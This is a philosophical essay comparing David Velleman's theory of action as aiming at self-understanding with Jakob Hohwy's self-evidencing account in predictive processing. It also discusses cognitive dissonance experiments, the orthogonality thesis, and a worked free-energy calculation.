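# Self-evidencing in predictive processing and the aim of making sense of oneself

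## Two theories of agents that keep themselves predictable

Philosophers of action ask what makes behaviour something a person does and not just something that happens to them. The philosopher David Velleman answers that to act is to aim at making sense to oneself. Cognitive scientists who work on predictive processing, a framework for explaining perception and action together, reach a similar-looking picture from a different starting point. On their account, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and an agent acts so that what it senses keeps fitting its model. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls the underlying process self-evidencing, in which the observations a model explains then count as evidence for that same model.

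An everyday example shows where the two accounts overlap. A man walks into his kitchen, cannot remember why he came, and stops. He could fill the kettle, open the fridge or go back to his chair, and he mildly wants to do each. Instead, he stands at the counter until he remembers that he wanted the scissors, and then he goes straight to the drawer.

On Velleman's theory, the man stops because he lacks an account of what he is doing. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, describes an inclination that holds an agent back from acting on his other motives until he has accepted that he is going to act on them. Once the man thinks "I'll get the scissors", the same inclination gives him a further motive to get them. In that article Velleman calls it an inclination towards conscious control of one's behaviour. Elsewhere he describes it as an aim at self-understanding, which means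 grasping what one does under a description that explains it by one's motives and circumstances. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, illustrates the idea with someone who wants coffee. He would know what he was doing if he walked into the kitchen and poured a cup, but not if he tipped the whole pot down the sink, so a desire to know what he is doing favours pouring the cup.

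A predictive-processing theorist would instead say that the man's model fails to predict his next input. The model predicted each step in the hallway, but at the counter nothing settles whether he will next see the inside of the fridge or the inside of a drawer. When he remembers the scissors, the model again gives a sharp prediction, and he makes it come true by walking to the drawer. This comparison is a reconstruction, since Velleman and the predictive-processing authors have written largely separately.

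### Constitutive aims

Velleman thinks self-understanding is the constitutive aim of action, an aim that behaviour must have to count as action at all. Katsafanas gives two conditions for a goal to be the constitutive aim of an activity: every instance of the activity aims at the goal, and aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. In chess, the usual model, checkmate seems to meet both conditions, since two people who move the pieces legally with no thought of checkmate are not playing chess. Players may want other things as well. Velleman points out that even someone who wants to lose to a sensitive eight-year-old has to keep pursuing the object of the game, however insincerely, or the child will complain that he has stopped playing.

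Velleman's main analogy, though, is belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* credits the slogan "belief aims at truth" to the philosopher Bernard Williams, and Velleman uses it to distinguish belief from similar attitudes. Someone who imagines something, or assumes it for the sake of argument, regards it as true for the moment, whereas a believer regards it as true in order to get the truth right. Velleman adds that the person need not consciously want this aim, because it can lie in the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs. He says something similar about action: a creature must be able to have action's constitutive aim before it is an agent, since having the aim is what turns its behaviour into action. If a constitutive aim had to be a conscious purpose, the error-reducing brain processes that predictive processing describes could not be candidates.

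The analogy has weakened since 1996. Singh's *What's in an Aim?* recounts how Velleman gave up this account of belief in response to the philosopher Nishi Shah. When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they consider only whether it is true, but wishful thinking also shapes what they believe. A truth-seeking disposition strong enough to explain why they consider only truth would rule out wishful thinking, and a weaker one wouldn't explain the deliberation. The failure of Velleman's account of belief doesn't by itself refute his account of action, but it leaves that account with less support.

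Constitutivism is the view that norms or reasons for action come from what it takes to be an agent. Its supporters want reasons that apply to everyone without positing free-standing moral facts. To derive reasons from agency, they need a further premise, which Katsafanas calls Success. It says that if you aim at something, that aim sets a standard for you and gives you reasons. A chess player, for example, has a reason to move a rook if the move brings checkmate closer. If all action has an aim, then every agent has reasons to do what serves that aim, whatever else they want. In *Teleology and Normativity*, Silverstein (2016) describes constitutivism as attractive because it offers a way to end a regress of "Why?" questions. If someone keeps asking why a ladder should have rungs, and why it should help anyone climb, eventually the only answer left is that this is what ladders are for. Constitutivists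 hope to find an equally final answer about action.

The philosopher David Enoch gives a well-known reason for refusing that answer. He imagines someone who is happy to perform "shmactions", events just like actions except that they lack the supposed constitutive aim. Katsafanas replies that this is incoherent if "action" covers all intentional activity, because then nothing could count as a shmaction. The reply seems right, but the less a constitutivist builds into the notion of action, the harder action is to escape and the less follows from it. Katsafanas thinks Velleman starts with a thin notion and then relies on a richer one. Velleman's arguments show that agents want some knowledge of what they are doing, but his conclusions depend on their wanting as much as possible. A person can aim to know about quantum physics and be content with a popular paperback, and perhaps a person can also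 aim to understand himself and be content with understanding a little.

Singh argues instead that an aim could be universal among agents and still have no authority over any of them. This is a serious objection if the project is to ground ethics. It matters much less for predicting what agents will do, since an aim that every agent has would shape behaviour whether or not anyone ought to follow it.

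### Predictive processing in outline

*Vanilla PP for Philosophers* (Wiese and Metzinger, 2017), an introduction for newcomers, describes the brain as having to work out what is causing its sensory input when the same input could have many different causes. The brain does this with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how the input comes about, including through the agent's own actions. Inferring causes from effects is hard, but if the brain already has a guess about the causes, it can predict their effects and compare them with its actual input to get the mismatch, called the prediction error.

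Their illustration is a teacher who finds a rude note on his desk in blue fountain-pen ink. Three pupils own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher picks a suspect, has that pupil write out the same words, and compares the two samples. If the ink differs, he moves on to the next pupil. His suspicion represents the hypothesis about a hidden cause, the fresh sample is the prediction, and the difference in ink is the error. A real brain can't test causes one at a time, because there are potentially infinitely many and the world keeps changing. Instead, it revises its estimates continuously and gives more weight to errors it estimates to be precise. Over the long run, on this view, these revisions approximate Bayesian inference, the standard rule for combining prior beliefs with new evidence.

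An agent can remove a prediction error by changing its model or by changing the world. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or can turn it on. Wiese and Metzinger count the second option among the core features of predictive processing, and they stress that it extends to regulating blood sugar and blood oxygen.

Velleman draws a very similar distinction. One can accept a proposition because it is true, or accept it in such a way as to make it true, and he thinks intentions work in the second way. The man who accepts that he will go to the drawer helps to bring it about that he goes. But Velleman confines this to propositions about one's own behaviour, whereas predictive processing extends it to anything an organism can sense and influence, including its own blood chemistry. Because the theories are alike, both face the same suspicion. A 1992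 review of Velleman's 1989 book, *Practical Reflection*, in the *Philosophical Review* objects that a belief which creates its own fact is not knowledge, because knowledge has to conform to facts that already exist. In *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, Hohwy concedes that self-evidencing can look perniciously circular, and he devotes a chapter to arguing that it still allows accurate beliefs.

The framework has a measure of how badly a model does with an observation. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the agent observes:

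surprisal = −log₂ p(observation)

Suppose the man at the counter might do any of eight things next, and his model gives them equal probability. Whichever he does, the resulting sight had a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is 3 bits, because 1/8 is a half of a half of a half. Once he remembers the scissors, the sight of the open drawer becomes nearly certain and its surprisal drops almost to zero. A sight can have surprisal without making him feel surprised. An open fridge would still have carried 3 bits, even though it wouldn't have startled him. Surprisal is usually too hard to compute directly, so the theory uses a substitute called free energy, which is never lower than surprisal.

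Hohwy distinguishes a "low road", on which predictive processing is an empirical hypothesis about how certain brains work, from a "high road", on which self-evidencing is an a priori way of describing any self-organising thing that exists. He takes the high road, and says it would make no sense to suppose that some organisms evolved self-evidencing and others did not. His claim has the same sort of generality as Velleman's claim about whatever acts, but it covers whatever keeps itself in existence. An engineer who takes the low road could still build a machine that does not work by predictive processing.

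### What a shared aim would mean for goals

If every agent must have a certain aim, some other aims might be incompatible with it. That would conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

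Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His claim concerns only what is possible in principle, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is less than some philosophers mean by "rationality". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom's claim requires only that the man could still plan brilliantly.

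A constitutive aim would add another exception, possibly a large one, because it would rule out any goal that an agent could not pursue while making sense to itself, however intelligent the agent was. This would require everything that Bostrom counts as intelligent to have the aim, but he explicitly leaves room for powerful systems so alien that they contain no clear counterpart to beliefs or desires. A constitutivist could decline to call such systems agents, but they would be just as able to count the grains of sand on the island.

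The aim would also have to clash with some goals, and Velleman's own account gives some reason to doubt that it would. Replying to critics in the *Symposium on How We Get Along*, he says that the aim is to do things only if they make sense, and that the agent must also have some motive for doing them. The aim therefore filters what an agent already wants to do. Counting sand would seem to make sense for a machine that wants to count sand and knows that it does. In *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, part of the same exchange, Philip Clark doubts that there need be a single general aim at all. A person hunting for his keys aims to find his keys, not to find things in general, and an agent might likewise aim, in each action, to do that particular thing only if it makes sense.

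The comparison between Velleman and Hohwy leaves three questions. The first is whether the two aims are the same, since a man who opens the fridge every time he enters the kitchen can predict that he will do it without knowing why. The second is whether doing nothing would satisfy both aims. Standing at the counter all afternoon would be easy to predict and fairly easy to explain, which is the basis of the objection that an agent governed by surprisal should shut itself in a dark room. The third is whether the aims limit the goals an agent could have, or whether a machine could meet both just by expecting to count sand and then counting it.

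## Velleman's account of action as aiming at self-understanding

### From a sob to a good cry

Velleman's book *How We Get Along* begins with someone who cries uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. The tears may look the same throughout, but on Velleman's view the sobbing only happened to her, whereas the good cry is something she does. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, explains that she has become aware of her grief and now sees crying as what it makes sense to do. If she had been unable to think what she was crying about, she would have asked herself why, and the tears would have tapered off.

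Her grief alone was enough to make her sob. It also motivates the good cry, along with a drive towards self-understanding. Velleman calls this drive a second-order motive because it concerns how she acts on her other motives. It can reinforce or oppose her grief but can't replace it. A person with nothing to cry about wouldn't start crying just to understand herself.

Velleman credits this drive with the features that distinguish action from other behaviour. At first the woman may not have noticed that she was crying, and she couldn't choose whether to cry. Something had caused her tears, but she wasn't crying for that reason. Once she settles into her good cry, she knows what she is doing, could have chosen to stop, and cries because of what there is to cry about. Velleman compares her to an improvising method actor, who really feels an emotion and lets it out in ways that suit the character,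 except that her character is herself and her circumstances are real.

The sob is a slightly unusual case, because the behaviour is under way before the drive begins to affect it. Usually the drive acts earlier, as with the man at the kitchen counter, who does nothing until he has settled on the scissors. Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains that the knowledge comes first because an agent wants to know what he is doing while he does it, and makes sure of this by settling beforehand what he is going to do.

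In a 2000 essay reprinted in *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) applies the same sequence to anger and matches it to ordinary talk of motives and intentions. When something provokes a man, his arousal already disposes him to behave in certain ways. He interprets the arousal as anger and thinks of something that would make sense in light of it, such as retaliating. The anger and the thought then together cause him to retaliate. The anger provides the force, and his wish to make sense to himself keeps that force in line with the thought. In everyday language, the anger is his motive and the thought of retaliating is his intention, which is an expectation that helps to make itself true. Velleman explains weakness of will partly by the fact that people sometimes form such expectations without having the motives to carry them out.

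### What "making sense" means

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy complained that Velleman moves back and forth between two aims, knowing what one is doing and knowing why one is doing it. Velleman replied that the agent wants a single description that satisfies both aims, because it implicitly explains the act in saying what the act is.

Dancy had also asked how such a theory could allow for reasons against doing something. Suppose he is out buying shoes and realises that he doesn't need any. "Buying shoes I don't need" accurately describes what he is doing, but it would be a useless answer if he asked himself "What am I doing?", because it gives no clue to why he would do such a thing. Velleman says that not needing the shoes counts as a reason against buying them by making the purchase harder to understand.

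In Dancy's other example, a torturer learns from his victim's screams exactly what he is doing, which is causing intolerable pain. Dancy asks why the screams don't then count as a reason to carry on. Velleman answers that the torturer learns from them only the effect he is having, and that knowing the effect of an act isn't the same as being able to explain the act. This answers the case as Dancy describes it, but it works less well for a torturer who enjoys hurting people and knows that he does, since the screams would then help him explain why he continues. Velleman also argues that people understand themselves better when they share a way of life with others and act in ways that others can understand. That would weigh against the sadist's enjoyment, but it wouldn't stop the screams from counting in favour of carrying on.

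Velleman says he borrows the phrase "it makes sense to do this" from theoretical inquiry, where something makes sense to a person if he can explain it. If he meant the phrase in its ordinary sense of "there is good reason to do this", his theory would amount to saying that people have reason to do what they have reason to do.

In his 1996 article, Velleman argues for wanting a definition with this much content. He points out that nobody can hunt for something described only as "the quarry", or play a game aiming only at "winning". A hunter needs to know that he is after, say, a fox, and a player needs to know what counts as winning. Similarly, someone who aimed only to do "whatever is rational" would have nothing definite to look for. Velleman proposes that an agent is looking for intelligibility.

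### Reasons for acting

On this theory, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would make doing it intelligible. Velleman distinguishes this from the claim that whatever explains behaviour is a reason for it. Parkinson's disease can explain why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. A person acts for a reason only when he responds to a consideration as justifying what he does.

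This account may seem circular. If a man's reason helps to explain his act, and is a reason only because it does so, then it seems to get its influence from itself. Velleman avoids the circle by requiring that the reason refer to something that was already moving the man, usually a motive. The man's anger disposes him to retaliate before he has thought about it. When he recognises the anger, retaliating becomes intelligible to him, and this recognition adds a second influence. Velleman thinks that Donald Davidson, whose work still shaped most philosophers' intuitions about action, conflated these two influences by treating being moved by a desire and a belief as the same process as being moved by a reason. Velleman holds that a person can be moved by a desire without acting for a reason, as the sobbing woman was.

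The theory also accommodates reasons that have nothing to do with achieving a goal. Many philosophers assume that a reason must show how an act would bring about something the agent wants. Velleman thinks that this is a prejudice, and he tests it against the reasons people actually give:

- Someone asks a man why he is whistling, and he says that he is happy.
- Someone asks a guest why she isn't having any wine, and she says that she doesn't drink.

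The whistler isn't whistling in order to become happy or to achieve anything else. One could invent a goal for the guest, such as protecting her health, but her answer was complete without it. Velleman allows that a determined philosopher could force most such answers, though not all, into the form of means and ends, but he thinks they fit it badly. His own theory covers them directly, since being happy makes whistling intelligible and being a non-drinker makes refusing wine intelligible. It also covers goals, because an act very often makes sense in light of the agent wanting something and expecting the act to produce it.

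Velleman's own distinction raises a challenge to the whistling example. Happiness may explain whistling as Parkinson's explains trembling, in which case the whistler is only reporting a cause. To answer this, Velleman has to say that the man's awareness of his happiness helps to keep him whistling, just as the woman's awareness of her grief helps to keep her crying. We can't settle whether it does by thinking about the word "reason".

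In reply to another critic, the philosopher Alfred Mele, Velleman says that the hypothesis that action has this aim gets its credibility from what it would explain. He does not claim to have proved it. One of his examples is decision theory, which requires a person's preferences to fit together in certain ways. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, it is hard to give any unified description of what he is after. Velleman argues that the axioms have authority because preferences that obey them can be given such a description, which lets the person understand himself.

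Velleman also tells Mele that he is describing paradigm cases of action, in which someone deliberates between alternatives and brings one about for a good reason. He thinks it depends on the context how far behaviour can differ from these cases and still count as action, and he has little interest in behaviour like chewing gum. This fits awkwardly with his statement ten years later that anyone whose movements aren't aimed at intelligibility isn't acting. If the concept of action has no sharp boundary, the aim is strictly universal only among the clear cases, and much of what people do each day may be more like chewing gum.

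### The psychological evidence

By 2000, Velleman had found that philosophers were generally unwilling to believe in a motive for doing what one understands, so he looked for evidence in social psychology. He started with Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose *Self-Consistency* was published posthumously in 1945. Lecky thought that people's behaviour expresses an effort to keep their self-conception coherent. He described an intelligent pupil who can't learn to spell despite years of extra lessons. The pupil has accepted that he is a poor speller, and according to Lecky he misspells words for the same reason he refuses to be a thief, because doing otherwise would clash with his idea of himself. Velleman thinks that Lecky overstated this, but would like to believe that there is some truth in it.

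The best-known research on motives of this kind concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their thoughts don't fit together. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, recruited 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter next told some of the students that his usual assistant was away and asked them to stand in by telling the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable and interesting. He offered some of them one dollar and others twenty. Students in a control group told no such story.

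Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 students who had become suspicious, refused the money or revealed the truth, which left 20 in each group.

| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Control, told no story | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to praise the tasks | −0.05 |
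| Paid $1 to praise the tasks | +1.35 |

The students paid one dollar rated the tasks significantly higher than the other two groups did. The students paid twenty dollars hardly differed from the control group.

Velleman explains the result by what each student could understand about his own behaviour. He suggests that the students actually lied because of the experimenter's quiet authority, a kind of pressure people are notoriously bad at noticing. For those paid twenty dollars, the money seemed an adequate explanation. Those paid one dollar had no such explanation, so they came to believe that they had enjoyed turning pegs, which made sense of having said so. The explanation works only if they also deceived themselves about when they had formed this opinion. A student who realised that he had changed his mind after speaking would still not know why he had spoken.

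Daryl Bem proposed instead that the students inferred their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would, without being driven by discomfort. Velleman replies that people don't bother to work out puzzling behaviour, including their own, unless they want to understand it, so Bem's account presupposes the motive it was meant to do without. He has more difficulty with other psychologists' suggestion that the students wanted to avoid looking foolish for having lied for a dollar. He admits that this wish probably played some part, and that if it explained everything, dissonance theory would lose most of its empirical support.

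In 2014 Velleman nevertheless called people's tendency to bring themselves into line with their self-conceptions "perhaps the most robust finding of social psychology", and he cited dissonance as evidence. Ten years later that looks too confident. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They tested a later design that had become standard, rather than the experiment with one and twenty dollars. In this design, students write in favour of something they oppose, usually higher tuition fees. Experimenters remind some students that they are free to refuse and instruct others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the students who feel free will change their opinion more, because they can't put their behaviour down to the instruction.

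The reminders made students feel freer to decline, with an average rating of 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 among those under instruction. But support for the unpopular policy rose by about the same amount in both groups, 1.00 point among the students who felt free and 0.97 among those under instruction, a difference well within chance. It rose by 0.47 points among students who wrote about something else. Arguing against one's own view therefore had a small effect, but people might be persuaded by arguments they have just thought up, whether or not they want to make sense of themselves. Vaidis and colleagues also found that, among the students who felt free, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort had been driving the change.

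Some critics blamed the design, saying that even the students under instruction had felt moderately free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in that condition and had still counted their results as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't refute dissonance theory. But the earlier studies of this type that they list don't inspire much trust either. Most had fewer than 25 participants per condition, and none averaged more than 70, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication.

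The result also counts against Velleman's reading, though he isn't its target. On his reading, a student who has been told to write has a ready explanation for what he wrote and should have less need to revise his opinion, but such students revised their opinions just as much. A defender of Velleman could say that all the students had a decent explanation, since the experimenters had told them that a university committee wanted arguments on both sides. That may be right, but then the experiment was a poor test of his hypothesis, and the many earlier experiments like it were poor evidence for it.

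A theory of action needs evidence that people's ideas about themselves shape what they do next. Dissonance experiments are not the most direct source of it because, as Velleman notes, by the time a student feels the discomfort he can no longer change what he did, only how he understands it. Velleman finds more direct evidence in an experiment by Miller, Brickman and Bolen on littering at an elementary school. Some children repeatedly heard that they were tidy, and others that they ought to be. Both groups littered less at first. The children who heard that they ought to be tidy soon went back to littering as much as a control group, while the others stayed tidier. But "tidy" is a compliment, and Velleman concedes that the children called tidy may have been trying to deserve it.

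Being called angry isn't flattering, so Velleman gives more weight to an experiment by Zillman, Johnson and Day, in which participants were angered and then exercised vigorously. Those who could retaliate some time after the exercise did so more intensely than those who could retaliate soon after it. The researchers explained that people who have just exercised know why their hearts are pounding. Later they are still somewhat aroused but no longer connect this with the exercise, so they think they are angrier than they are and behave accordingly. Arousal alone can't explain the pattern, since it should have been strongest straight after the exercise. But mistaking arousal for anger might simply make people angrier, in which case they retaliated out of anger and not out of a wish to behave as they thought an angry person would.

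The clearest evidence would be people acting in line with an unflattering view of themselves when they could easily do better. Aronson and Carlsmith reported something like this in 1962. They led some participants to believe they were failing at a task and then suddenly succeeding, and these people changed many of their successful answers when given the chance. Velleman himself says that later researchers replicated the result only some of the time.

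Velleman drew tentative conclusions from all this in 2000. He thought that even if people turned out to lack the motive, his theory would still show that a creature could be an agent in the full sense, since a creature with the motive would be one. That matters if the question is whether agency is possible, but it gives no reason to expect every agent to have the motive.

### Where the will comes from

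If people do have the motive, Velleman thinks it is the general human aim of understanding the world, turned on oneself, so it needs no special origin. Tamar Schapiro, in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, quotes his description of the starting point as a "voracious appetite" to understand things. A creature with this appetite tries to explain the weather and its neighbours' behaviour, and once it is aware of itself, it tries to explain itself too.

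A creature trying to understand its own behaviour has an option that it lacks with the weather. It can wait to see what it does and then work out why, or it can refrain from doing anything that it doesn't already understand. Refraining is the easier route to understanding, and a creature that takes it has begun to control its own behaviour. It holds back until it settles on an act that its motives would explain, and then carries it out. The will is therefore a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness, and the account doesn't need a separate faculty for making choices.

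This account needs appealingly few assumptions to explain how self-control could arise, but it is less clear that it explains why anyone *ought* to do what makes sense. A reviewer of *How We Get Along* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that if norms are puzzling for someone with a scientific picture of the world, then finding norms within psychology adds to the puzzle.

### What Velleman withdrew in 2004

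The philosopher Nadeem Hussain had similarly argued that someone might see that a consideration would help to explain an act and still wonder whether to do it. Velleman replies that an agent deliberating about what to do can't be indifferent to what makes sense, because trying to make sense of his behaviour is part of deliberating. He can stop being an agent, for instance by dozing off, but he is still one while he deliberates about whether to stop.

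Velleman had said that the aim of action need not be the person's own and might belong to a sub-personal system, meaning some mechanism inside the person. He saw that this left a problem, because people have many mechanisms that they don't identify with. Someone with an allergy can regard the swelling in his nose as a nuisance, even though his immune system is working as designed. If the drive towards self-understanding were just another mechanism, he could apparently view it with the same detachment, and it would be hard to see why its promptings should count as his reasons.

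So Velleman withdrew the claim. He now says that the inclination towards self-understanding *is*, functionally, the agent, since the behaviour it guides is what counts as the agent's doing. A person can examine this inclination and even dislike it, but he can't detach himself from it, because he needs it to reflect at all. Velleman still denies that self-understanding has to be an end, something the person sees himself as pursuing and might mention among his reasons.

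Velleman also gave up trying to reduce the norms of belief to natural facts about how minds regulate beliefs. Following Nishi Shah, he came to think that people accept the norm that they should believe only what is true, and that in accepting it they endorse and tighten something their minds already largely do. He admits that this contradicts the introduction to his collection.

Velleman explains action in the same way. People already tend to do what they can understand, and they adopt a norm of doing what makes sense. Adopting it helps them understand themselves further, because a person who is consciously "for" some things and "against" others has a general description of himself to live up to. The drive for self-understanding therefore leads people to endorse that drive. This explains how the norm could arise and last, but Velleman grants that having the drive doesn't oblige anyone to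 approve of it. He also knows that many philosophers think intelligibility has nothing to do with acting correctly.

Of the two withdrawals, the one about sub-personal systems matters more for a comparison with predictive processing. Before 2004, Velleman could have allowed that an error-reducing mechanism in the brain has the aim of action by itself. Now the aim must be the person's own, although it needn't be conscious, since in 2014 he still described practical reasoning as the conscious tip of an "unconscious iceberg". Anyone who identifies the aim with reducing prediction error would have to show that the behaviour it guides is something the person does, and not something that happens to him, like a sneeze.

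## Self-evidencing and active inference, step by step

### A footprint in the snow

Comparing Velleman's aim with the reduction of prediction error requires knowing what an agent is supposed to reduce and how acting reduces it. *The self-evidencing brain* (Hohwy, 2016) borrows the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who in 1965 applied it to certain explanations. An explanation is self-evidencing when the event it explains is an "indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for the explanation itself.

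Hohwy adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A woman sees a footprint in the snow outside her window and decides that the best explanation is a burglar. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is also her evidence that there was a burglar.

This circle is harmless because she can see the footprint and brings in the burglar only to explain how it got there. She would be reasoning badly if she cited each as proof of the other, since neither would then have independent support.

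A self-evidencing explanation can also be strong. In another of Hempel's examples, astronomers explain the pattern of dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of elements such as hydrogen in its atmosphere. The lines may be their only evidence of the hydrogen, but they are very good evidence if we know from physics that such lines appear only when hydrogen is present. A footprint is weaker evidence of a burglar because a postman could have left it.

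Hempel and Lipton both noticed that the circle does become vicious when the evidence itself is in doubt. Suppose the neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the print to frighten her. She can't reply that it must be genuine because there was a burglar, since her only reason to believe in the burglar is the print. She needs other evidence, such as a broken lock.

### From hypotheses to agents

According to Hohwy, a brain is in much the same position as the woman at the window. Its generative model supplies hypotheses about what is causing its sensory input, and the brain adopts the one that best explains that input. The input then counts as evidence for the model that supplied the hypothesis. Statisticians measure this support by model evidence, the probability a model assigns to an observation, taking into account all the hypotheses the model allows. Surprisal falls as this probability rises,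 so an agent that keeps surprisal low is also gathering evidence for its model.

Hohwy then treats the agent itself as the model. He quotes Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle, which claims that any system that keeps itself in existence can be described as minimising free energy. Friston argued in 2010 that if an agent is a model of its surroundings, then by minimising surprise it gathers as much evidence as it can that it exists. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, give the example of body temperature. Sensing a temperature of around 37 °C is better evidence that one is still alive than sensing a temperature far from it. Being out of water is a highly improbable state for a fish, and a fish that doesn't avoid it will soon die.

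Hohwy changes Hempel's idea considerably by adding a condition about existence. Under his definition in *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, a self-evidencing model exists because of its use in explaining observations. Hempel's burglar, by contrast, was there or wasn't, whether or not anyone explained the footprint. The "self" in the term refers primarily to the model, not to anyone's sense of who they are. Friston has since taken up the term, and in The Montreal Review's *If I Exist I Have Adapted* he calls self-evidencing his favourite interpretation of the principle.

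One might doubt that evidence is what keeps an agent alive. A nurse can tell from a reading of 37 °C that her patient is alive, but the patient needs to *be* at 37 °C and has no use for evidence of it. Hohwy's 2016 article suggests an answer. A brain has no access to the world apart from its input, so it can't compare its model with the world directly. It can only compare the input it predicted with the input it received. To keep the body at 37 °C, it has to keep up the signals that normally indicate 37 °C. This seems right as an account of regulation, but it also means that a brain could keep up the signals while the body's condition got worse.

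Hohwy accepts a sceptical consequence of this. The woman can test the neighbour's suggestion by checking her locks, but someone who wonders whether *all* her sensory input is the work of a hoaxing scientist can only check it against more sensory input. Hohwy thinks a Bayesian account of the mind can't avoid this, and in his 2026 book he still describes self-evidencing agents as epistemically solitary, even though the world constantly affects them.

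The woman at the window comes across her evidence, but an agent can also go looking for it. Someone who already suspects a burglar might walk to the window to check for prints, and a print would support her suspicion just as well. Hohwy calls this active inference. The term now refers to the account on which agents choose actions by inferring which ones will produce the observations they expect and reduce their uncertainty. According to the publisher's description of Hohwy's 2026 book, an agent is distinguished by actively seeking out sensory evidence for its model of itself and the world.

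Action creates a problem that Hempel didn't have to consider. The woman could go outside and stamp a footprint in the snow herself. She would then see what the burglar hypothesis predicts, but the print would be worthless as evidence, because it would be there whether or not a burglar had come. Yet on the active-inference account, agents make their own predictions come true all the time. Whether this is cheating depends on what the prediction is about. Stamping in the snow produces the footprint but doesn't produce a burglar. If the woman expects to be well fed and therefore eats, she produces the sensations she expects and also makes the expectation true.

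### Free energy and a growling stomach

Suppose the woman's model allows only two states of her body, fed and hungry, and that she can observe only whether her stomach growls. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to her being fed and 0.1 to her being hungry. It gives a growl a probability of 0.1 if she is fed and 0.8 if she is hungry. The overall probability of a growl is therefore

p(growl) = (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.17

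and its surprisal is −ln 0.17, or 1.77 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. When her stomach growls, Bayes' rule tells her how far to revise her belief. Hunger contributed 0.08 of the 0.17, so the probability that she is hungry is now 0.08/0.17, or 0.47.

This was easy because there were only two states to add up. A model with thirty yes-or-no causes would have over a billion combinations, and Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, note that for models as complex as those of real organisms the calculation becomes intractable. An agent can instead hold an approximate belief and improve it by lowering its free energy. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, include this formula for it, here with o for the observation and s for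 the hidden state:

F = D_KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- o is the observation, in this case the growl.
- s is the hidden state that caused it, fed or hungry.
- q(s) is the agent's current belief, meaning the probability it gives to each state.
- p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation.
- p(o) is the probability of the observation according to the model, so −ln p(o) is its surprisal.
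- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first distribution is from the second. For each state, one multiplies q(s) by ln(q(s)/p(s|o)), and then adds up the results.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it can never be negative because ln x is never greater than x − 1. Inverting the ratio inside the logarithm reverses the sign, so the negative of the divergence is the sum of q(s) × ln(p(s|o)/q(s)). That sum can't exceed the sum of q(s) × (p(s|o)/q(s) − 1), which equals the sum of p(s|o) minus the sum of q(s). Both distributions add up to 1, so this difference is zero. Free energy is surprisal plus the divergence, so it can never be lower than surprisal.

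The formula seems to require the two quantities that the agent can't calculate, p(o) and p(s|o). Da Costa and colleagues' derivation shows why it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, p(s|o) is equal to p(o,s)/p(o), where p(o,s) is the probability of the observation and the state together. After this substitution, the two appearances of p(o) cancel, leaving

F = the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), weighted by q(s)

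The agent can calculate p(o,s) directly from its model. For a growl and hunger together, it is 0.1 × 0.8. The agent still has to average over states, so theorists usually restrict q(s) to simple forms that keep the average manageable.

Da Costa and colleagues also write free energy as complexity minus accuracy, two quantities that are easier to interpret. Complexity is the divergence between the agent's new belief and the belief it held before the observation. Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the new belief. The table compares three ways the woman could respond to the growl. It lists the negative of accuracy as "misfit", so that complexity and misfit add up to free energy.

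| Belief that she is hungry | Complexity | Misfit | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, her old belief | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 0.47, as Bayes' rule recommends | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 0.90, an overreaction | 1.76 | 0.43 | 2.19 |

If she ignores the growl, her belief explains it badly. If she becomes almost sure that she is hungry, she explains it well but abandons too much of what she previously believed, and her free energy is higher than if she had ignored the growl. Hohwy argues in his 2026 book that scientists make the same trade-off in inference to the best explanation, seeking a hypothesis that fits the evidence without assuming too much.

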